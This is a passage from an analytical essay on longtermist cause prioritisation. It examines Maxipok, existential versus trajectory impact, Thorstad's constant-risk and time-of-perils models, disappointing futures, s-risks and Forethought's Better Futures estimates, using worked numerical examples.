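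MacAskill warned in a forum comment against confusing P with the chance that humans survive. A permanent dictatorship would lower P even if nobody died.

MacAskill and Assadi use these terms to state a precise version of Maxipok. According to this version, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact must also be close to near-best on existential impact. For illustration, they suggest "near-best" could mean achieving 90 per cent of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88 per cent.

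The greatest total gain in the table is 3.2 units, and only the constitution reaches 90 per cent of that, which is 2.88. The greatest existential impact is 2 units, and 88 per cent of that is 1.76, but the constitution has no existential impact, so the precise version of Maxipok fails. If none of the projects could raise K above 100.1, the stockpile would be the only near-best project, and the precise version would hold. So the disagreement is about how much people can change K.

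Forethought's *Better Futures* gives rough figures that MacAskill describes as close to his own views. He puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century at more than 80 per cent, but expects the surviving future to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. If the best feasible future is worth 100 units, a surviving future is worth 10, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 per cent, the expected value is 8 units. Eliminating existential risk this century would add 2 units, while making every surviving future as good as possible, without reducing the risk, would add 72.

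These figures show how much P and K could improve, but not how hard it would be to improve them. Because expected value is P multiplied by K, raising either by a tenth of its present size gives the same gain. Raising P from 80 to 88 per cent adds 0.8 units, and so does raising K from 10 to 11. MacAskill's numbers leave more room to raise K, but that favours work on K only if people can achieve some of the extra increase with reasonable effort.

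### A safer world that is worth less

Maxipok can also lead people to do harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this with an imaginary case, Strong World Government. Small terrorist groups can now kill everyone on Earth with advanced biological weapons, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

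Suppose the future is worth 100 units if humanity survives and nobody forms the government. Without the government, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 units. With it, humanity is certain to survive this threat, but the future is worth only 95 units. The existential impact is a gain of 1 unit and the trajectory impact is a loss of 5, so forming the government lowers expected value by 4 units. Forming it is still the better choice under Maxipok, because it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99 to 100 per cent.

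The government would be worth forming if it made the future less than 1 per cent worse. At exactly 1 per cent, both choices have an expected value of 99. More generally, the largest loss of quality worth accepting is 1 − Pb/Px. That limit would be 20 per cent if the government cut extinction risk from 20 per cent to zero, but only about 1.2 per cent if it cut the risk from 20 to 19 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the threat lasting only one century. If terrorists instead posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each of the next 100 centuries, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them without the world government. If the government would eliminate this risk, and most of the future's value comes after those centuries, then it would be well worth giving up 5 per cent of the future's value. People who find the world government attractive may be imagining a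 danger like this one. If so, they can support it on grounds of expected value and don't need Maxipok.

The permanent increase in authoritarian control causes a loss of only 5 per cent, far below the 50 or 90 per cent thresholds for existential catastrophe that Greaves considered. If the threshold were low enough to include this loss, Maxipok would correctly count against the government, since forming it would make a catastrophe certain. But a mildly disappointing future would then count as a catastrophe.

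### Just below the threshold

The threshold can also lead people to work on the wrong danger. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a badly designed global institution will permanently destroy 40 per cent of the future's value, and a 1 per cent chance that a pandemic will cause extinction. Taken separately, the expected loss from the institution is 0.10 × 40 = 4 per cent of the future's value, and the expected loss from the pandemic is 1 per cent.

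If a catastrophe must destroy at least half the future's value to count as existential, only the pandemic counts. Under Maxipok, a foundation that can afford to eliminate only one of these dangers would therefore choose the pandemic, even though fixing the institution would do four times as much good.

If the institution threatened to destroy 51 per cent of the future's value instead of 40, the expected loss would rise by only about a quarter, from 4 to 5.1 per cent. But the estimate of existential risk would jump from 1 per cent to nearly 11, and the foundation would change its mind, treating the institution as its top priority instead of as irrelevant. Calculating expected value avoids this jump, because a small change in the size of a loss makes only a small change to the expected loss.

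Lowering the threshold to 30 per cent would bring the institution into the category, but it would make the formula less accurate. The formula gives every existential catastrophe a value of zero, even though the institution would leave 60 per cent of the future's value intact. Anyone who uses a low threshold therefore has to consider how much value would be left after each catastrophe, as well as how likely it is.

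These cases prove that Maxipok can favour the worse action, but because the figures are invented, they don't prove that it often does or that the mistakes are large. A reader of Forethought's forum post *Against Maxipok* complained that it offered an existence proof rather than the practical guidance on finding something better that would justify abandoning the rule. The post suggests other priorities, such as delaying irreversible decisions about space, but the reader saw no direct argument that pursuing them would do more good, in expectation, than following Maxipok.

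The loss from following Maxipok is also limited. A person who follows it always picks the action with the greatest existential impact, so any better action must have a greater trajectory impact. The loss can't exceed the difference in trajectory impact between the two. In Strong World Government, that difference is 5 units and the loss is 4. If people can barely affect how good surviving futures are, the difference will always be small, and following the rule will do little harm.

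### What a percentage point is worth

Reducing existential risk by one percentage point may be worth much more in one case than in another, even if the two actions have no other effects. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows this with the constant-risk model, which he credits to Ord. In that model, cutting this century's risk, r, by a fraction f without changing later risks gains f × v, where v is the value of one century.

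Cutting this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value and a chance at all the later ones, which together are worth v/r. The expected gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv. When r is higher, a cut of a given fraction removes more percentage points of risk, but humanity is also likely to die out sooner anyway, and the two effects cancel exactly.

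Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century's value, whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1. Reducing it by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is one-twentieth of a century's value if the risk is 20 per cent per century and a whole century's value if it is 1 per cent. Thorstad concludes that, other things being equal, people who think existential risk is very high should value each percentage point of reduction less.

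The model also creates a problem for Maxipok if an OK outcome means avoiding existential catastrophe forever. If the risk is the same in every century, the probability of that is zero whatever anyone does. Maxipok would then treat all actions as equally good, although some would give humanity a much longer future than others. Considering only the risk in the present century, as Forethought does in its estimate, would avoid this problem, but it also requires knowing what the later centuries are worth.

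Later centuries may be much better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad lets the value of each century grow in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half a century like the present one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 50 centuries if it is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries at the higher risk and nearly 50,000 at the lower. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but a high risk in every later century still removes most of the benefit.

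Thorstad also considers an action that reduces the risk in every century. If the risk starts at 20 per cent per century, cutting it by one-tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century's value, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth the value of 45 centuries. Eliminating the risk for ever would have infinite value in the model, but he knows of no proposal that could do it.

### Whether the danger will pass

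The usual reply is that the danger is temporary, which would make averting a catastrophe now worth far more. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous stage in a civilisation's history the time of perils, and thought it would end if people learned to control the technology that could destroy them.

Thorstad accepts that this could make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable again if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives his estimates of the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a 20 per cent risk in each dangerous century. The unit is the value of one century.

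| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, even a very safe future afterwards adds almost nothing, because humanity is unlikely to reach it. Thorstad compares this to a person's survival. Someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, should go to great lengths to reduce the danger. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

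Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how greater wisdom would reduce the risk so much, so quickly. Others hope that settling space will make people safer. It would protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural existential threats at about one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A colony on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile artificial intelligence that had taken over the Earth.

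Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model one of the better arguments that existential risk might rise for a few centuries and then fall towards zero. In the model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction usually fear new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. And risk falls in the model only if societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they don't do now.

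It is also a strong assumption that the risk stays constant. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that even a risk of one in 10,000 per century would leave humanity almost no chance of lasting ten billion years. The commenter found this absurd, since a larger and richer civilisation should be harder to destroy and would spend more on protecting itself. Thorstad replied that humanity has a lasting chance of survival only if the risk keeps falling fast enough, and that somebody needs to explain why it would.

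Another commenter thought that a temporary danger was no more surprising than a permanent one. Humanity's long history suggests that the risk used to be low. If it is high today, it might stay high or fall again, and the commenter saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high. Someone else replied that Thorstad doubts the more specific claim that a short period of danger will be followed by very low risk, and that the risk might also rise and fall repeatedly. The commenter admitted overlooking that possibility, and now thought that general considerations like these might justify between 90 and 99.9 per cent confidence that Thorstad is right, but not near certainty.

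Even a small probability that existential risk will fall sharply may be enough for the defenders. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk will stay high for two centuries and then fall to one in a billion per century. If that happens, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16 million centuries in Thorstad's model. The expected value of the cut is therefore at least about 160,000 centuries, even if it achieves nothing otherwise.

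Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, accepts that this reasoning has force but gives a low probability to one popular version of the story, in which safe and powerful artificial intelligence ends the danger. He lists 18 premises it may need, including that such systems can control every other existential risk, that the future will be good for animals as well as people, and that very large populations have correspondingly large moral value. He warns that some of the premises may be unnecessary. But if all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 15 per cent.

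Bernard concludes that anyone who relies on this version alone must be comfortable letting a probability below 1 per cent decide what to do. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, denies that longtermists need to rely on such small probabilities. It quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to call survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. It also argues that the risk could be constant but much lower than people suppose. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that an estimate of about 0.1 per cent per year was at least ten times too high. In the constant-risk model, dividing that figure by ten increases humanity's expected future from about 10 centuries to about 100.

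A short future would also make trajectory changes less valuable, as Thorstad notes, because there would be fewer centuries to improve. Suppose the risk this century is 20 per cent, and one project cuts it to 19 per cent while another makes every century 1 per cent better. If surviving this century would give humanity five centuries' worth of value, the first project adds 0.05 centuries' worth and the second adds 0.04. If survival would give it ten million centuries' worth, they add 100,000 and 80,000. Whether the danger will pass therefore greatly affects how either project compares with helping people alive today, but it doesn't affect which of the two projects is better, provided that the improvement lasts as long as humanity does.

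## How should mediocre futures and futures worse than extinction be counted?

Sorting futures into existential catastrophes and OK outcomes works well if every catastrophe is about as bad as extinction and all other futures are about equally good. But a civilisation might survive in comfort for billions of years and still achieve only a tiny share of what it could have. Or it might survive and spread suffering across the galaxy, which could be far worse than dying out. Under maxipok, it is unclear whether the comfortable future counts as OK, and the miserable one counts as no worse than extinction.

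### Disappointing futures

In *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, Dickens (2020) describes a disappointing future as one in which humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never realises its potential. In his main example, present trends continue. The population levels off at about 10 billion, poverty ends, people become somewhat happier and nobody settles another planet. Wild animals continue to suffer, perhaps so much that their misery outweighs all human happiness.

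Staying on Earth is a great loss only if each additional happy person adds as much value as the last. Dickens points out that most arguments for putting existential risk first rely on the same premise, so people who make those arguments can't easily dismiss his.

He gives an example in which extinction, a future confined to Earth and a settled galaxy are equally likely, and the settled galaxy is worth a trillion times as much as the Earthbound future. If the Earthbound future is worth 1 unit, cutting its chance by one in a billion adds 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 units, while eliminating the risk of extinction adds only a third of a unit. But Dickens explains in a footnote that this assumes a humanity saved from extinction always stays on Earth. If it settled the galaxy half the time, eliminating extinction would be worth about half as much as eliminating the Earthbound future, rather than a trillionth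 as much.

Dickens gives several reasons to expect disappointment. Civilisation has mostly improved lives through trades that benefit both sides, and neither animals nor people who don't yet exist can trade. People also often fail to live up to their stated values. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32 per cent of respondents said animals should have the same rights as people, while only about 5 per cent were vegetarian. Interstellar travel is also extremely difficult and offers no obvious profit. He finds all these arguments plausible but none strongly compelling.

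Dickens also surveyed members of a Facebook group for effective altruists and got 12 replies. On average, they gave humanity a 19 per cent chance of achieving its potential and a 39 per cent chance of a disappointing future, which leaves 42 per cent for existential catastrophe. For each question, at least one person answered 0.1 per cent or less and at least one answered 90 per cent or more, so the averages are not very informative. However, Dickens needs only a rough comparison. He argues that disappointing futures are about as bad as existential catastrophes when compared with the best outcomes, and that the two are within a factor of ten of each other in probability.

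Even that comparison may count some futures twice. Ord put the chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential at about one in two. Dickens notes that either Ord thought disappointing futures very unlikely or he was already counting them as existential catastrophes.

### Lost compared with what?

Readers of the essay disagreed about how to classify such futures. William Kiely, who had proposed an absolute threshold of 10³⁰ units, noted that a future could exceed that figure and still be less than 1 per cent as good as the best one. Its inhabitants might flourish for billions of years in ways people today can't imagine. It felt wrong to him to say that an existential catastrophe had preceded all that. The independent researcher Michael St Jules replied that the feeling might be a reason to reject the theory that people should maximise expected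 total wellbeing. On that theory, the gap between a wonderful future and the best one may be far larger than the gap between extinction and the wonderful one, and the word "catastrophe" is supposed to convey how much is at stake.

Kiely and St Jules were using different baselines. Suppose the best attainable future is worth 100 units and the expected value of the future is 10. An event then settles humanity permanently in a future worth 10. That is 90 per cent less than the best future, but no less than humanity could expect before the event, so under Greaves's definition there was no catastrophe, whatever threshold people choose.

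Both baselines give awkward results. If people measure losses against expectations, a mediocre settlement looks less catastrophic the lower their expectations were. The same settlement would have meant losing 83 per cent of the future's value if the expected value had been 60. If they measure against the best future, an event could double humanity's prospects from 5 to 10 and still count as an existential catastrophe, because it closed off the remaining 90.

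The choice of baseline doesn't affect comparisons of expected value, because a settlement worth 12 units is 2 units better than one worth 10 on either baseline. It does matter for Maxipok, because it determines which outcomes are OK. If only futures close to the best are OK, Dickens's own guess that civilisation has a 1 in 50 chance of achieving its potential puts the probability of an OK outcome at about 2 per cent. Maxipok would then favour work on the quality of the future, but improving a future from 10 units to 40 would still count for nothing. People would also have to say which futures are nearly the best, and part of the rule's appeal was that they didn't have to.

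Linch, another reader, thought that for almost any specific idea of what makes life go well, the best future according to other plausible ideas would achieve far less than 1 per cent of the possible value. So even if an OK outcome only had to reach 1 per cent of the best, existential risk might exceed 99 per cent, though Linch suspected that the argument was missing something. St Jules suggested dividing the universe's resources among the competing ideas. With five ideas and equal shares, each could achieve roughly 20 per cent of the value it would assign to using all the resources its own way, if supporters didn't waste resources fighting and nobody's ideal was abhorrent to the others. That is well above a threshold of 1 per cent but below one of 50 per cent.

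### Survival multiplied by quality

Forethought's *Better Futures* multiplies S, the chance of surviving this century, by F, the share of the best feasible value that humanity can expect if it survives, and so avoids classifying mediocre futures. With MacAskill's rough figures of 80 per cent for S and 10 per cent for F, making every surviving future as good as possible would add 36 times as much value as making survival certain. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much value as making survival certain.

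Closing the gap in quality (F) is worth S(1 − F), and closing the gap in survival (S) is worth F(1 − S). Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) gives a range of estimates for S and F. If S is 65 per cent and F is 50 per cent, the gap in quality is 1.9 times as important as the gap in survival. If S is 99 per cent and F is 1 per cent, it is 9,801 times as important.

These ratios depend on a narrow definition of failure. In the *Supplement*, humanity fails to survive if, by 2100, something has nearly guaranteed a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100 per cent is the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A permanent dictatorship worth 1 per cent of the best future therefore counts as survival. Suppose humanity has an 8 per cent chance of the best future, a 72 per cent chance of futures worth 0.2 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of extinction.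 On Forethought's definition, S is 80 per cent and F is about 10 per cent, so nearly all the room for improvement is in making the surviving futures better. But most people would call the futures worth 0.2 per cent existential catastrophes. If they are, humanity has an 8 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the future is as good as possible when it does, and all the room for improvement is in reducing existential risk. An F of about 10 per cent doesn't show whether the surviving futures are mostly mediocre or are split between excellent and nearly worthless.

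Forethought adds that worlds in need of rescue may have worse prospects than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent of the best, while the badly run world has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. The average risk is still 20 per cent, and the average value is still 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly run, so the rescued future is worth only 1.9 per cent on average. Eliminating all the risk then adds 0.38 percentage points, rather than the 2 points calculated from the averages. Forethought concedes that the relationship could go the other way. For example, if computers can be made far more efficient, an AI takeover may be more likely, but each computer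 could also support more value if humanity avoided one.

MacAskill considers the difficulty of improving surviving futures the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. A single foundation can pay for pandemic protective equipment, but fair rules for dividing up other star systems would probably require an international agreement. Forethought guesses that the quality problem is about 100 times larger and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Together, these guesses favor work on quality by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Forethought's more modest conclusion is sensible because it regards the difficulty as the least certain of the three estimates, and underestimating it a thousandfold would eliminate the whole advantage.

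### The 2025 debate week

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether the next available worker or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by making surviving futures better (Tremlett 2025, *Discussion Thread*). Users voted by placing their pictures on an axis from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The closing post, *Best of*, showed the final vote as an image but gave no totals in the text.

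People who wanted to prioritise preventing extinction often granted that better futures might matter more but doubted that anyone could bring them about. Nick Laing thought the effects of work on the long-term future would fade almost to nothing within 20 years, and asked for an example of such a project from 20 years ago that still mattered. Tremlett also worried about imposing present values on the future. A vision of the future that he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now, whereas most moral views favour preventing extinction. Ozzie Gooen thought that much of the work on better futures looked like competition for resources, since giving utilitarians 5 per cent more of the universe would leave 5 per cent less for everyone else.

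The other side argued mainly that work on making the future worthwhile is neglected. Derek Shiller said that everyone has reasons to fear extinction, but few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another user objected that nearly every political movement tries to improve the future. Shiller replied that most of them assume the world will keep working much as it has for the past 50 years.

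MacAskill tried to put a number on the difference in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion that Tremlett organised for the same week. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk of death. At that price, removing a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country is worth more than $1 trillion to Americans alone. MacAskill didn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he thought there was no comparable demand for putting distant star systems to good use. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for much smaller trade-offs could show what people would pay to avoid extinction.

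The vote is a poor guide to what people think of Maxipok, because the question was about extinction rather than existential risk. Tremlett's footnotes defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life from Earth, so it might not count as extinction if AI killed every human and carried on without us. Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore classed nearly all existential risk from AI as a question about the value of surviving futures, and voted against giving priority to preventing extinction. Kiely thought the definition was so far from the ordinary meaning that he ignored it. Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing with the statement, but would have leaned towards agreeing if it had compared existential risk with helping humanity thrive.

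Estimates of the risk varied with the definition too. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, put the chance of literal extinction this century at much less than 1 per cent. MacAskill gave 1 to 5 per cent for passing a point after which intelligent life from Earth would inevitably die out. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought it about 90 per cent likely that a superintelligent AI would wipe out the biosphere this century unless governments prevented its construction. He didn't think the AI would count as surviving life that mattered morally.

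### Futures worse than extinction

Some voters weren't sure that survival was good. John Salter thought that the far future looked bad on average, and that reducing extinction risk would therefore only make the bad outcome more likely. Others worried that people would treat conscious machines as they now treat farm animals.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the danger of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Significance is measured against the amount of future suffering that people could expect and might be able to influence. Some s-risks are also existential risks, but neither category contains the other. Extinction would end humanity's potential without creating vast suffering. A civilisation that spread both great happiness and great suffering across the galaxy would bring about an s-risk, but might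 not be an existential catastrophe. A permanent galactic tyranny over miserable subjects would be both.

Few people want such a future, but it could happen without anyone wanting it. In the comments on Dickens's essay, Kaj Sotala quoted a paper of his that uses factory farming as an example. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, mostly because they wanted cheap meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. Competition might cause similar suffering in minds running on computers if anxious minds worked harder than happy ones. The example also gives some reason for hope, because the desire for cheap meat would help end the suffering if meat grown from cells became cheaper. In the debate thread, Dylan Richardson argued that engineers could design machines to suit their work, whereas farm animals are badly suited to crowded sheds. Another user replied that a productive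 machine need not be happy, and nobody knows enough about consciousness to say who is right.

Extinction and a galaxy of misery both count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome, gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Suppose a good future is worth 100 units, extinction 0 and the miserable future −200. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future adds 1 unit of expected value. Moving it from the miserable future to the good one adds 3 units, though both changes raise the probability of an OK outcome by the same amount.

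### The value left after a catastrophe

The formula that splits an action's benefit into existential and trajectory impact assumes that catastrophes leave nothing of value. To include futures worse than extinction, let L be the expected value of the future if an existential catastrophe happens. As before, P is the probability of avoiding one and K is the future's expected value if humanity does. The expected value of the future is then

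PK + (1 − P)L.

Subtracting the baseline b from the result of action x gives

PxKx + (1 − Px)Lx − PbKb − (1 − Pb)Lb.

Adding and subtracting PxKb and (1 − Px)Lb and then collecting terms turns this into

(Px − Pb)(Kb − Lb) + Px(Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px)(Lx − Lb).

The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, which now depends on how much better a good future is than the average catastrophe. The second is the familiar trajectory impact. The third, (1 − Px)(Lx − Lb), is the benefit of making catastrophes less bad if they still happen. Forethought gives the example of ensuring that a hostile AI produces a somewhat better future even if it kills everyone.

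Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of a good future, a 19 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of the miserable future, with the same values as before. The average catastrophe is then worth L = −10, and the future as a whole is worth 78 units. Three imaginary projects could improve it. Bunkers shift one percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future, and a treaty against tyranny shifts half a point from the miserable future to the good one. A fail-safe ensures that machines which seize power will never create suffering minds, so the miserable future becomes as empty as extinction. None of the projects changes K, so the second term is zero.

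| Project | P | L | First term | Third term | Total gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bunkers | 81% | −10.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Treaty | 80.5% | −5.1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Fail-safe | 80% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under maxipok, the bunkers rank above the fail-safe, which counts for nothing, but the fail-safe has the higher expected value. The bunkers' third term is slightly negative because they prevent only the milder kind of catastrophe, so the catastrophes that remain are worse on average.

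Forethought's survival model has no L because it treats the future after a failure to survive as worth approximately zero. A deeply negative future has a value far from zero, so it counts as survival of very low quality. In the example, the chance of survival would be 81 per cent and the average value after it about 96.3, which again gives 78 units, but the fail-safe would now reduce the chance of survival by a percentage point. MacAskill accordingly describes s-risks as a problem of flourishing, although he says the *Better Futures* essays are mainly about improving good futures.

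The first term also shows when survival is worth pursuing, since it is positive only if Kb is greater than Lb. Forethought simply assumes that the surviving future has positive value on average. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* questions a similar assumption. Preventing extinction makes a long, happy future more likely, but also a long, miserable one. Longtermists have to show that the first effect outweighs the second, perhaps by appealing to the historical rise in wellbeing, or by combining work against extinction with work to improve the future.

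Whether survival is worth having depends on how likely a miserable future is and how much suffering counts relative to happiness. In a draft estimate that accounts for uncertainty between moral theories, MacAskill gives suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. Suppose a humanity that avoids extinction will have either a happy future or an equally large and intense miserable one. If suffering counts four times as much, survival is worth having as long as the chance of misery is below 20 per cent. If it counts ten times as much, the limit is about 9 per cent. MacAskill suspects, though he is far from certain, that work to gain more of the possible good is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks, because he expects bad things to be less common than missed opportunities for good and because s-risks seem hard to reduce.

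Suffering-focused views reverse the usual priorities more completely. A negative utilitarian, who thinks that only reducing suffering matters, can never give a surviving future a value above zero, so preventing extinction is at best neutral unless it also prevents suffering elsewhere. Colbourn asked Salter why someone with such a gloomy view of the future wouldn't try to cause extinction. Salter replied that it would be hard to do so without breaking good rules against lying and killing. St Jules added that such a person could argue against work to prevent extinction without breaking those rules. Most people who worry about s-risks needn't accept negative utilitarianism, since they can value happy lives and still think that the worst futures deserve more attention than extinction.

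In the 2013 email that Beckstead published with his essay, Bostrom agreed that making outcomes of negative value less likely was "obviously important". He called it one of several second-order effects that the simple concept of existential risk leaves out, and said its importance depended partly on unsettled questions about value. "Second-order" is fair if catastrophes mostly leave futures worth close to zero, but it doesn't fit the example above, where even a 1 per cent chance of misery makes the fail-safe's third term nearly twice as large as the bunkers' first term.

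## Would a civilisation that survives end up close to the best future?

In his 2013 email to Beckstead, Bostrom conceded that people would need a more complicated calculation if likely futures didn't divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. But he gave two reasons to expect a sharp division. Extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many civilisations that are good enough might "asymptote to the optimal track", getting ever closer to the best course open to them.

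Nobody disputes that extinction differs sharply from survival, so the disagreement is about the second reason. If Bostrom is right, mediocre futures will mostly improve until they are nearly as good as possible. Beckstead replied that people would need to be highly confident of this before the astronomical waste argument alone could show that reducing existential risk matters more than other trajectory changes.

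### Two clusters

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's remark into a precise claim, which they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe has a significant chance of being close to zero, a significant chance of being very large, and little chance of falling in between. Dichotomy also requires that no action can move the future to a value outside those two clusters. If futures now cluster at 0 and 100 units but a treaty could guarantee one worth 60, Dichotomy is false.

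Maxipok follows from Dichotomy only with two more assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi accept. The first is that people can meaningfully change the probability of the catastrophe cluster. The second is that moving a future within a cluster changes its value very little compared with moving it between clusters. If both hold, an action's trajectory impact is always small, so nearly all of the best action's value must come from reducing existential risk.

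The second assumption has to be stronger than it sounds, because the spread in value within the upper cluster must be small compared with the expected value people can actually add by reducing extinction risk, as well as with the gap between the clusters. Suppose extinction is worth 0, surviving futures are worth between 99 and 100, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival. Cutting the risk by two percentage points adds about 2 units of expected value, while raising every surviving future from 99 to 100 adds only 0.8. But if the best available project can cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it adds about 0.1, and raising the surviving futures to 100 adds eight times as much.

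Maxipok doesn't require the upper cluster to be near the best future. If every surviving society would end up worth 10 units out of a possible 100, whatever anyone did, making survival more likely would still be the only way to help. Maxipok depends on surviving futures being about equally good and hard to change, and Bostrom's optimal track is one explanation of why they might be.

One reader of the article thought that this form of Dichotomy was implausible from the start, and doubted that Bostrom would have endorsed it. The reader preferred a weaker claim, that most lock-ins that would predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves. On this view, a strong world government that permanently makes civilisation 5 per cent worse is possible but unusual,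 and Maxipok could still guide many decisions.

### Would people find the best future and choose it?

*Beyond Existential Risk* interprets Bostrom as suggesting that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls objects that come close enough into orbit or onto the surface, while the rest fly past. Societies might be drawn towards a good future in a similar way if people eventually work out what is good and act on it. Competition between cultures might also push every society towards the same form, though not necessarily a good one.

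In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future can be likely even if it is a very narrow target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The best future might likewise be likely if most people with power came to agree about what was good, were right about it, and cared enough to bring it about.

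A permanent dictator would not have to do any of this. With no rivals, he would be free of the competition that might force other societies into one form. He might learn what is good and not care. Or, if believing something is good tends to make people want it, he might refuse to listen to moral arguments so that his aims wouldn't change. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a nearly ideal future.

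Most people today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought argues that they needn't share the same basic values to agree on this, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter both want to cure diseases. With enough technology, the first might prefer undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any desires left, which the second would consider a poor life. Small differences in values that hardly affect what people want now could therefore lead them to want very different futures as technology advances.

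People who worry about AI already disagree in this way. The forum's *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* contrasts the view that a great future must have recognisably human values with the view that it must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. Supporters of both views want to prevent obvious catastrophes, but they may disagree deeply about what should happen afterwards.

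Past moral progress gives some reason for optimism. Most countries have abolished slavery, and even dictatorships now pretend to be democratic. But people who grew up with modern values will naturally judge that history has moved in the right direction. And some of that progress happened because mistreated people could protest, strike and persuade others. The roughly 200 million chickens that people kill each day can't do any of those things, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

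Superintelligent advisers could settle many factual disputes and point out bad reasoning, which would remove some moral disagreements. They could also consider moral questions for far longer than any person can. But people might not want the results. In Forethought's example, someone buying a birthday present for a partner might conclude, after countless years of reflection, that the partner's interests deserve no special weight and that the money should go elsewhere. Few people would act on that conclusion today just because an adviser predicted they would eventually reach it.

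Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, reflection may lead many people to the same beliefs, but they may find the truth too strange to want to act on it. If there aren't, morality may be closer to what each person already wants, but people have less reason to end up wanting the same thing. Even two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters may disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and which kinds of minds should have them. A future designed by one might then lose most of the possible value by the other's standards.

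How much they would lose depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than good ones, which is a question about value rather than convergence. Dichotomy also allows a small probability of intermediate futures, so the possibility of a dictator who might do anything refutes it only if there is a reasonable chance that such a dictator will take over, or that people can affect what he does. The wider disagreements about morality are more damaging to Dichotomy because they would remain even if nobody seized power.

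### What very rich people would buy

People might not need strong moral motives if they were rich enough. Economists say that a person has quasilinear preferences when her satisfaction, U, has the form

U = f(x) + g(y).

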